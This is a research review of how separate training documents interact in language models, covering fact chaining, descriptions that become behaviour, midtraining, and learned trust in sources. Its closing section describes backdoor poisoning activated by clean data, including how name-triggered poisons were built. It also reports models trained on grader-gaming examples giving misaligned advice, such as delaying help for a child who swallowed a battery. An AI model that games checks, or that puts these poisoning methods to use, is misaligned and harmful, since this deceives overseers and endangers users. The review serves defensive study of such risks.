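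Longer chains fit the layer account less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions about real facts that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. They inserted the model's internal activations into another prompt to find out which entities the activations encode. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 4 on average, but the first bridge entity became readable at the question's subject only between layers 5 and 6. A model that worked through the hops in order would have to find the bridge first. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, and suggest that models recall many related facts in parallel and then select among them.

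### When two facts do combine

Llama 3 8B did better than chance when Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a triplet into the same training document. A simple explanation is that Russ and Showing now occur in the same text, so the model can learn to associate them directly, without going through Hay. When the researchers put facts about three other triplets between the two, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other triplets, accuracy dropped to chance, though the loss remained slightly better than random. A model could also beat chance by memorizing which cities appeared in the same document as Russ and guessing among them, so these results are weak evidence of reasoning. But they do show that the effect of the same two sentences can depend on whether they share a document.

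The models also succeeded when one of the facts came from pretraining. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 17 small datasets, each containing about 20 facts that linked fictional people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. The researchers then asked who created her favorite language, which the model could answer only by combining the new fact with what it had learned about Scala in pretraining. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the pretraining facts about 65% of the time, so perfect chaining would have answered roughly 65% of the two-hop questions correctly. It answered about 20% correctly without writing out intermediate steps. Since nothing in its training data mentioned both Nadia and Scala's creator, a memorized association can't explain its correct answers.

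A fine-tuning document can therefore have a joint effect with pretraining documents that nobody thought of as part of the same dataset. Balesni and colleagues explain only tentatively why models can combine an invented fact with one from pretraining but fail to combine two invented facts. When a model learns about Russ, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, and when it learns about Hay's birth city, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. Nothing in training forces the two internal representations to match. A real entity such as Scala has appeared in both roles many times, so its representations may already match.

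### How pretraining prepares a model to use new facts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model combines a new fact with an old one. They distinguish three groups of components. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights, upstream components turn the question into a form that retrieves the fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved information into an answer. To find the informative components, the researchers gave one component at a time its fine-tuned weights, left the rest of the model as it was before fine-tuning, and measured how much the score for the correct answer rose.

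Researchers taught OLMo-7b new facts, some usable as the first step of a two-step inference and others as the second. "John Doe lives in Tokyo" is the first step in working out which language is spoken in his city. "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" is the second step in working out who is mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. They then repeated the training with some of the model's 32 layers frozen. The table gives the average rank of the correct two-step answer among the options, where 0 means it ranked first.

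| Frozen layers | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly whichever layers were trained. But it could make little use of a fact as the first step if the fact was stored only in the late layers, or as the second step if it was stored only in the earlier layers, so layer order does matter.

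These results also weaken the evidence from Balesni and colleagues' first intervention, which confined the second facts to layers 12 to 24. In OLMo-7b, a second-step fact needed the last eight layers. If Llama 3 8B is similar, the intervention stored those facts in the wrong layers. Even then, layer order would not fully explain the failures, because Balesni and colleagues' models also failed when all layers were trained, and OLMo-7b succeeded under that condition.

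Feng, Russell and Steinhardt propose that models develop this machinery in pretraining when they are trained on a consequence of a fact they have already learned. A model that has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo can use that fact to predict "Japanese" in a later document about the language people speak in his city, whereas a model trained on the later document first can only memorize the consequence.

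To test this, the researchers assigned animals to cities and invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained copies of the model on the same facts and implications in different orders, then taught each copy "dax" facts about new people. Copies trained on the facts first, or on facts and implications mixed together, could usually infer the matching "wug" statements. Copies trained on all the implications first did much worse, although they had learned the training material equally well. The order also mattered in three other models. The effect of two sets of documents can therefore depend on their order, which the expression *f*(A and B) leaves out.

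In a further test, they isolated what the model had learned from the implications. Let *W*_F be the weights after training on the facts, *W*_FI the weights after further training on the implications, and *W*_F′ the weights of another copy, which had learned different pairings of people and cities. They added the change from the second stage to that other copy:

*W*_graft = *W*_F′ + (*W*_FI − *W*_F).

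The combined model ranked the implications of its own, different facts at 1.13 on average, compared with 9.13 without the addition. In a control, adding the change from training on the implications alone gave an average rank of 8.38. So the implications had taught the model a procedure that worked on facts it had never seen alongside them. The first addition also transferred some memorization, since the model became better at the original implications.

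### How small transformers learn to chain facts

Researchers can control all of a model's training data if they train a small model from scratch. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found that such models learn to chain facts reliably only after training far past the point where they fit the training data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, identified three stages in how a model learns to chain two facts. They trained an eight-layer model on single facts about invented symbols and on two-hop questions that used only some of those facts. The model first memorized the data. It then began to answer new two-hop questions that combined facts from the training questions. Much later, it could also answer questions whose first fact had appeared only on its own in training, but it never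 learned to use such a fact as the second step.

The team confirmed this by removing selected facts from the second position in every training question. The model failed on test questions that needed those facts there, although it had seen the same facts in the first position. It could reliably find the bridge entity. Even in the memorization stage, the researchers could read the correct bridge from a middle layer about 92% of the time for facts used in two-hop training, but the model could not use it.

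Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. When a small transformer learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer, and its upper layers only convert that answer into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they learn to do only if training used that fact as a second step. The team therefore built a "looped" model, which runs its input through the same layers twice so that the layers that learned the single facts also do the second lookup. This model could answer every type of two-hop question in the test.

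The same limit appears with ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data raised accuracy on questions about those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine formats the team tried. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to chain facts.

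That rule seems too strict for large pretrained models. OLMo-7b could use a newly learned fact about Tokyo's mayor as a second step without having practiced using it that way. Tokyo's frequent role in linking other facts during pretraining may have helped. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) lends some support to this idea, though its experiments tested a different kind of inference. It distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can recall but does not use this way. How easily a linear function could read a fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning predicted generalization better than recall did.

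Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data a small model needs grows exponentially with the number of hops in the chain, and the number of layers it needs grows linearly.

### Memorized shortcuts

Tests on real facts can make models look better at chaining than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer correctly without working out the year, either because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appeared together so often in its training data or because it guessed a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

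Llama 3 8B performed at chance when combining two invented facts, but it appears far more capable with real ones. In Liu and colleagues' data, it correctly answered 609 of the 1,029 two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, or 59%. The figure was 41% for both three-hop and four-hop questions. If the model were working through each step, one would expect a fourth step to lower its accuracy, so shortcuts probably account for part of its success.

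When Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on real facts, they filtered out some shortcuts by dropping questions that a model could answer without the first entity or the first relation. Many of the models scored zero on most categories of question when they had to answer directly.

### Newer models

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to combine facts that nobody has reason to mention together, such as by asking which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. In January 2026, models were tested on a set of such questions without written reasoning. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop and 3.9% of three-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions.

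The two newer models' figures were obtained with filler tokens, meaningless text such as the numbers from 1 to 300 placed between the question and the answer. Filler gives the model more positions at which to compute before answering. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a smaller benefit in mathematics, where filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

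Gemini's scores are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off its reasoning. The test supplied the beginning of Gemini's answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Hidden reasoning could still have inflated the results, although the near-chance scores on four hops suggest that it did not. The questions also came from a small number of templates, and scores varied with the choice of facts. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

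OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can chain more facts than this. To answer one question, the model must identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30% of its attempts. When the question instead described Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra scored 70%. It scored 62% when the question also replaced the Danube with "the longest river flowing through Ulm", and 20% when it also replaced Ulm with Einstein's birth city. Sol scored at most 4% on these three versions. The test was informal and used 24 handwritten prompts, but Astra's score fell with each added step, as one would expect if it were really chaining facts. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which may help for the reason Zhang and colleagues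 give.

A broader measure of what a model can do without written reasoning is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate this at about three minutes for GPT-5.5, doubling roughly every year. Their trend projected about seven minutes by 2028, but early indications suggest that Astra is already at about 30 minutes.

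These tests of newer models use facts from pretraining, so they leave open whether Astra would connect Russ with Showing after being fine-tuned on separate documents about Russ and Hay.

### What written reasoning changes

That question matters less for most uses of a model, because current models usually reason in writing before they answer. Once a model has written "Hay", it only needs to recall one fact, which all four of Balesni and colleagues' models could do. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason first, it answered 96.8% of the January 2026 questions correctly, including the four-hop questions that every model failed without reasoning.

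Models can still fail to chain facts when they write out their reasoning. When Balesni and colleagues left the step-by-step examples out of the training data, Llama 3 8B became much worse at chaining the new facts, even when it wrote out the steps. The model also has to identify each fact as relevant and recall it when it is needed.

A model that fails to connect two harmless documents in an immediate answer may connect them after writing one sentence of reasoning, so the failure is weak evidence that the documents are safe together. Anyone who reads that reasoning could see the link, but only after the model has been trained. A reviewer checking the two documents separately would still have found nothing wrong with either.

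## Documents that change what is learned from other documents

The documents about Russ and Hay each contain one part of the answer. Documents can also interact when one contains no part of the answer but affects what the model learns from the others. For example, varied biographies of some people can let a model answer questions about other people, whose own biographies stay the same.

### Descriptions that turn into behavior

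In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether training a model on descriptions of a chatbot's behavior makes the model behave as described. They invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German; Aardvark, which answers with a country's international calling code; and Albatross, which answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their answers. Then they asked it questions under a prompt that named one of the chatbots, and did not let it reason in writing before answering.

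When the training data repeated a single sentence about each chatbot 300 times, the model behaved correctly in at most 6% of tests, averaged over the seven chatbots. The rate before fine-tuning was 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%.

Another experiment added descriptions of three more chatbots and examples of their answers, from which the model could learn that descriptions predict behavior. These examples improved accuracy on the original seven chatbots when the descriptions varied, but accuracy stayed at the baseline when the model had only copies of one sentence.

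There were as many paraphrases as copies, and they all state the same fact, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. It is less clear that the behavior required a combination of paraphrases. Some phrasings may teach the behavior well by themselves, and the sentence the researchers copied may not have been one of them. To rule this out, they would have had to train separate models on 300 copies of each of several paraphrases.

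In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". Some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin and others that Pangolin answers in German, so the model had to chain two facts, as in the questions about Russ. The best model, LLaMA 13B, averaged 9%. This is weak evidence of chaining, because a model that answered every prompt in German would be right for one chatbot in seven and score about 14%. With one prompt, GPT-3 answered most of the questions for Pangolin in German, which Berglund and colleagues think only out-of-context reasoning can explain. A model trained without the documents about Latent would be a better comparison than the untrained one.

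### Descriptions that change the effect of later training

The same team found much stronger evidence of a joint effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They asked LLaMA 7B for movie reviews, in English and under Pangolin's name. The program awarded up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 more for writing in German. One group of models had first trained on the chatbot descriptions, and a control group had trained on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin.

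After 500 steps, the models trained on Pangolin's description answered in German 88% of the time and scored 9.16 points. The control models never found the reward for answering in German; they learned to write positive reviews instead and stayed at about 0.95 points. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

A short calculation shows why the description made such a difference. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers in German and θ the log-odds of that chance. German earns an average of 10*p* points, and the rate at which this grows with θ is

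10*p*(1 − *p*).

If the model answers in German 1% of the time, the slope is about 0.1. If it does so one time in a million, the slope is 0.00001, which is too small for reinforcement learning to have much effect. The description therefore only had to make the model answer in German occasionally. The same reinforcement learning then changed the log-odds by very different amounts in the two groups, so the interaction does not depend on measuring in percentages.

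These runs cover all four combinations, because the start of each one shows how the model behaved before reinforcement learning. Removing less than 10% of the earlier fine-tuning data eliminated the effect. By the end of training, the models also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot, so their behavior no longer depended on what the description had said about Pangolin in particular.

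Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied the reverse inference, from behavior to description. (Abduction means inferring the most plausible explanation of an observation.) They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots: Pangolin, Albatross (in a version that gives wrong yes-or-no answers), and a new one, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which the assistant had answered in German, and asked the model for its name. The model said Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when there were no earlier answers. It failed the test for the other two chatbots, and was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's answers than before. The smaller GPT-4o mini failed for all three.

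A second experiment put the examples of behavior in the training data instead of the prompt, so it tests for a joint effect between two sets of documents. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with a rising share of words beginning with a vowel, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. A model already trained on the chatbot descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while a control model without the descriptions needed all seven to reach that level. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

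The researchers measured all four combinations of descriptions and examples, but their control skipped the first stage of fine-tuning. That stage also made the model's answers shorter, and it may have had other side effects. Training the control on descriptions of unrelated chatbots would have shown whether the description of Axolotl itself made the difference. The model's statements about its identity are also inconclusive. It called itself Axolotl more often during the first two rounds, but by the sixth it did so less often than before the examples. The result also comes from a single chatbot, so it is suggestive at best.

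### When the examples fit more than one rule

Training examples often fit several rules, and descriptions in other documents can influence which rule a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. In the toy example from their post, the fine-tuning data only expressed preferences among cheeses. One model had already trained on documents that attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to support for America. After fine-tuning, each model generalized according to the value in its earlier documents.

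Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this idea in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and in this study it used documents that describe how an AI should behave. The models' task was to assign crews to trading voyages. One model trained on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dispatchers who follow a charter that ignores cost, and another trained on the same amount about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two rules always lead to the same crew. In new cases where the rules lead to different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the profitable crew 92% of the time.

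The examples were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. Determining whether the examples were also necessary requires testing models trained on the documents alone.

The effect was also fragile. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favored profit over the charter, the charter model's rate fell from 90% to 13%. The opposite replacement lowered the profit model's rate from 92% to 46%. Yet the charter model could still recite the charter and still claimed to prefer following rules to making money, so a conversation with it would not have revealed the change. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) had found on a smaller scale that descriptions affect how a model generalizes, but less than conflicting demonstrations do.

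Descriptions had a weaker effect on rules that the examples never demonstrated. In one experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a separate test, models that had learned four rules of an invented programming language from documents followed them less often after fine-tuning on examples of four other rules. Most of these figures come from a single training run per condition.

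It is also unclear how long such effects last. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding positive writing about AI to the pretraining data improved a model's behavior even after fine-tuning on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports that the effects of similar documents tended to disappear once a model had been trained to reason.

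### Learning which sources to trust

People give more weight to a statement if its source has been right before. Language models can learn to do something similar from ordinary training, without anyone labeling the sources as good or bad. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because the training procedure isn't designed to produce it.

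They took 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with random aliases. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" links the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra. The first string is a tag that stands for the source, and the researchers chose it at random so that it would have no prior meaning. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. For 1,000 people, the definitions had one tag and always agreed with the answers: if xyz is Cleopatra, then xyz was a queen. For another 1,000, they had a second tag and were always wrong.
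2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, about 320 with each tag. All of these definitions were correct, and there were no questions about the new aliases to confirm them.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when an alias's definition had the tag that was reliable in the first stage. They describe the difference as small but significant over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

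The difference between the tags is small, but the evidence that it is an interaction is unusually good. The difference requires both stages, because without the first the tags are random strings that should on average have the same effect, and without the second the model has no information about the new aliases. Converting the scores to another scale could not remove the interaction. When the team made each tag right half the time in the first stage, the model no longer distinguished between them.

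When the second stage included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, the model identified the people they described even better than those whose definitions had the reliable tag. This result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. It may mostly have learned to discount the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain the result, and it did not recur when they combined the two stages into one.

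They have a partial explanation of how one set of documents can change the effect of another. Training takes small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the current document. A step of size η on a definition *d* changes the error on a question *q* by approximately

−η ∇*L*_d · ∇*L*_q,

where ∇*L*_d and ∇*L*_q are the gradients, the directions in which each error rises fastest. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also helps with the question. But both gradients depend on the model's current weights, which the first stage has changed. Documents about Cleopatra can therefore affect how much the model will later learn from a definition about Darwin.

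To test this, the researchers measured the gradients for new aliases before the model had trained on them. The gradients of a definition and its matching questions were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. It is unclear why training produces this alignment. One possible cause is the randomness of training on small batches of documents, which tends to favor weights at which different documents have similar gradients. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches weakened the effect, but they also made the model worse at the whole task.

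The effect also appeared in several other language models and in an image classifier. Among the Pythia models, it became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. However, all the data were artificial, and the researchers list a test on real training data as future work.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar result with invented news sources. Their training data described 60 chatbots, and two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, always disagreed about what a chatbot does. Further documents confirmed one of the two accounts for 40 of the chatbots, and the researchers asked GPT-3 what the other 20 do. The model gave TechNews's account 98% of the time when TechNews had been right about all 40, 92% when it had been right about three quarters of them, and 60%, close to an even split, when each outlet had been right half the time. These figures measure only whether the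 model repeats a description. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

A good record could also help a source spread false information. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags 95% predictive in the first stage, the model absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions with the other tag. The documents that build a source's record can all be true, so a reviewer would have no reason to remove them.

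### Facts that a model has memorized but can't use

A model can reproduce a document word for word and still be unable to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, covering facts such as birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

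After pretraining on one biography per person, the models predicted the first word or word piece of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught them to answer the questions about the first half of the people almost perfectly. But they could answer hardly any about the other half, even though they had memorized those biographies equally well. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the data did not help. Varying the pretraining data did, as did mixing the questions into it:

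| Pretraining data | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five rewordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five rewordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, mixed with questions about half of the people | 86.6% |

The last condition uses the same kinds of documents as the first, but the model trains on the biographies and questions together. The model seems to learn the facts about the first half of the people from the questions, then connect them to the biographies and apply that connection to everyone else. As in Feng, Russell and Steinhardt's experiments on new facts, the effect of two sets of documents depends on when the model trains on each.

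Allen-Zhu and Li studied what variety changes by testing how early in a biography a simple classifier could read a fact from the model's internal activations. With a single biography per person, it could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text. The model had tied the employer to everything that came before, as if "born on October 2, studied at MIT" implied "works at Meta". A question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply those cues. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the model had attached the facts to the name, so the classifier could read nearly every fact before any of them appeared.

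Variety in other people's biographies can have the same effect. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the pretraining data and fine-tuned on questions about celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had only one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not help, so the improvement can't have come simply from more data.

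This is the strongest case of a joint effect in this group of experiments. The biographies of the original people alone gave 4.4%. The celebrities' biographies contain no information about the original people, so a model trained only on them could only guess, as could a model trained on neither set. The two guessing rates cancel in the interaction formula, which leaves 86.8 − 4.4, or about 82 percentage points. Someone looking for the source of a correct answer about an obscure person would be unlikely to check the biographies of unrelated celebrities.

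Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, mathematically analyzed a simplified model to explain why fine-tuning on questions about some people can let a model answer questions about others. In their account, a model stores a fact together with the phrasing in which it learned it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning connects the question format to those phrasings, so it has to cover enough of the phrasings but not every fact.

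Suppose there are 50 phrasings and fine-tuning asks about 20 people. If each person's birthplace appeared in one random phrasing, the chance that none of the 20 birthplaces appeared in a given phrasing is (49/50)²⁰, or about 67%. If each appeared in five, the chance is (45/50)²⁰, or about 12%. A fact about someone else that also appeared in five phrasings is then very likely to share at least one phrasing with the facts used in fine-tuning. Xu and Chen's experiments with GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model followed the predicted trends, though their proof covers only a one-layer model and artificial sentences.

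Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, found a similar pattern in list completion. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model should work out that the list is about countries and continue with Greece. They trained a two-layer network on artificial data of this type. It learned the facts in pretraining but scored close to zero on such lists. After fine-tuning on lists about half of the subjects, it could complete lists about the other half too. The fine-tuning data contained no facts about the other half, and pretraining alone had not been enough, so this is also a clear joint effect, although in a very small model.

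### Skills that need more than one stage of training

Skills, like facts, can depend on several stages of training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems. They could vary the number of steps a problem takes independently of the setting of its story, such as a zoo or a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was right.

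In one experiment, pretraining included problems of up to 20 steps in a familiar setting but only two-step problems in a new one. Reinforcement learning then covered both settings at all lengths. When the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the model to solve problems in it. At 1%, which was still about 100 million tokens, it succeeded even with 20-step problems. The researchers report gains of up to 60% in the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

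These results are good evidence that the earlier exposure was necessary for reinforcement learning to work. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary too, because a model that had already practiced 20-step problems in one setting might have transferred some of that skill without it.

The difficulty of the problems matters because, as in the German experiment, reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. After the model was pretrained on problems of 2 to 10 steps, practice on problems of 11 to 14 steps improved its results on those and on longer ones. Practice on problems of 7 to 10 steps made it more consistent on familiar lengths, but did not increase the share it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. The model almost never earned a reward on problems far beyond its ability.

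Zhang and colleagues also compared ways to divide a fixed amount of computing between midtraining and reinforcement learning. On the hardest problems, a mixture of the two did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone. Extra training can't explain the gain, because the total computing was fixed, but the gain doesn't establish that the two interact. A mixture can do better because each kind of training has diminishing returns. If each contributed the square root of its share of the computing, an even split would give √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41, compared with 1 for either alone, even though the two contributions only add.

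## Clean data that activates a harmless-looking poison

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, biographies of celebrities let a model use facts it had already memorized about other people. Clean documents can similarly activate a backdoor. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that a poison with almost no effect by itself can start to work when someone adds harmless data of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience that claims diluting a remedy strengthens it. They trained models on the poison alone, the clean data alone and mixtures of the two, so their measurements can be used to calculate an interaction.

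### Number lists that teach a model to answer in German

The main experiment is a variant of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. To make the poison, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to respond only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The same model without the German instruction wrote the clean lists, for users with other names or no name. They kept only lists of whole numbers in the requested format, so the training data contained no German.

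They then fine-tuned new copies of the model on the lists and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story. Only some of the prompts included the name Michael.

| Training data | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000 lists, for as many steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | at most 4% |
| 30,000 clean lists | 0% |
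| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% |

The model trained on the largest mixture never answered in German when the prompt had another name or no name. Since the poison and the clean lists each give 0% alone, the interaction is about 72 percentage points. The second row of the table rules out extra training steps as the explanation, and the third rules out a shortage of poison.

In another series of runs, the training set always had 30,000 lists and only the share of poison changed. The rate of German answers to Michael rose to a peak of 58.7% at 30% poison, then fell to 0% when every list was poisoned. A second, independent set of runs reached only 36.7% at 30% poison and peaked at 35% poison, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. But in both sets, replacing most of the poison with clean lists created a backdoor that training on poison alone did not.

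Each 0% for a poisoned training set comes from about 150 answers, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The researchers also measured how far training had shifted the model's activations in the direction in which the German instruction shifts them, and found that the poison alone does have a small effect. The instruction itself shifts activations by 736 units at the layer they examined. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units for prompts with Michael's name and 51 for prompts with other names. In a student trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, it was 600 units for Michael, and the activations for other names barely moved toward German. They examined only one student of each kind, but a twentieth of the poison had produced six times the shift for Michael. This suggests that the jump in German answers is not just an effect of measuring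 in percentages.

### Bird names, gamed tasks and handwritten digits

To find out whether the effect was peculiar to subliminal learning, the team tried three settings without a teacher model.

In the first, the poisoned examples showed a user named Michael asking for a bird species and getting a name from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that is no longer in use, such as "Arctic Yager". Betley and colleagues had found in 2025 that training on such names could make GPT-4.1 respond like someone from the 19th century. In the clean examples, users named James and Alice got bird names from the same book that are still in use. When trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B took on a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael on unrelated topics such as energy and immigration. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%.

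The language model that scored these answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that it had counted from a different small model, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. Many of the others contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only in answers to Michael. The true rates are probably lower than reported, but the behavior seems to depend on the name.

The next case involves inoculation prompting, a technique for limiting the harm from bad training examples. During training, developers add an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to behave that way when nobody asks. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in four settings that models trained this way learned less unwanted behavior, with little loss of desired skills.

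For the poisoned examples, Clarke and colleagues used the examples of an assistant gaming its grading criterion, under an inoculation prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. The clean examples were the untrained model's answers to similar tasks, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt were misaligned. When only 194 were poisoned and the rest clean, the rate was 15.7%. In one answer, the model advised someone to wait and not call anyone about a child who might have swallowed a button battery. Under the normal assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

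This effect is much smaller than the one with German. The rate under the inoculation prompt was 5.4% after training on clean examples alone and 4.3% before any training, so the interaction is 15.7 − 6.7 − 5.4 + 4.3 = 7.9 percentage points, or about 0.7 in log-odds. The comparison isn't exact, because the fully poisoned set contained five times as much poison as the mixture, but this makes the mixture's higher rate more surprising.

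The last setting is a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poison consisted of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white square in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The training set also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the square. The researchers then tested how often adding the square to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 made the network classify it as a 7, although none of those digits had been poisoned. This happened 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the square to the training set, it happened 60.5% of the time. The number of training steps was fixed, so the network trained on each poisoned image about 8 times with the added images and 38 times without them.

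Results for the digits 0 to 4 suggest why the clean images mattered. After training without them, the network classified 83.5% of these digits as 7 even when they had no square, because it had learned to label low digits as 7. The clean images contradicted this pattern, so the square became the only reliable sign of the label 7, and the network applied that rule to other digits too.

### What the effect depends on

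The poison needs a feature that the clean data lacks. When the team removed the names from the number lists in nine settings, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all of them, including some where it had been above 90%.

The clean data also has to resemble the poison. In the inoculation experiment, the team kept 20% of the examples poisoned and replaced the clean ones with public datasets:

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
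|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions (CodeAlpaca) | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions (Open-Platypus) | 7.6% |
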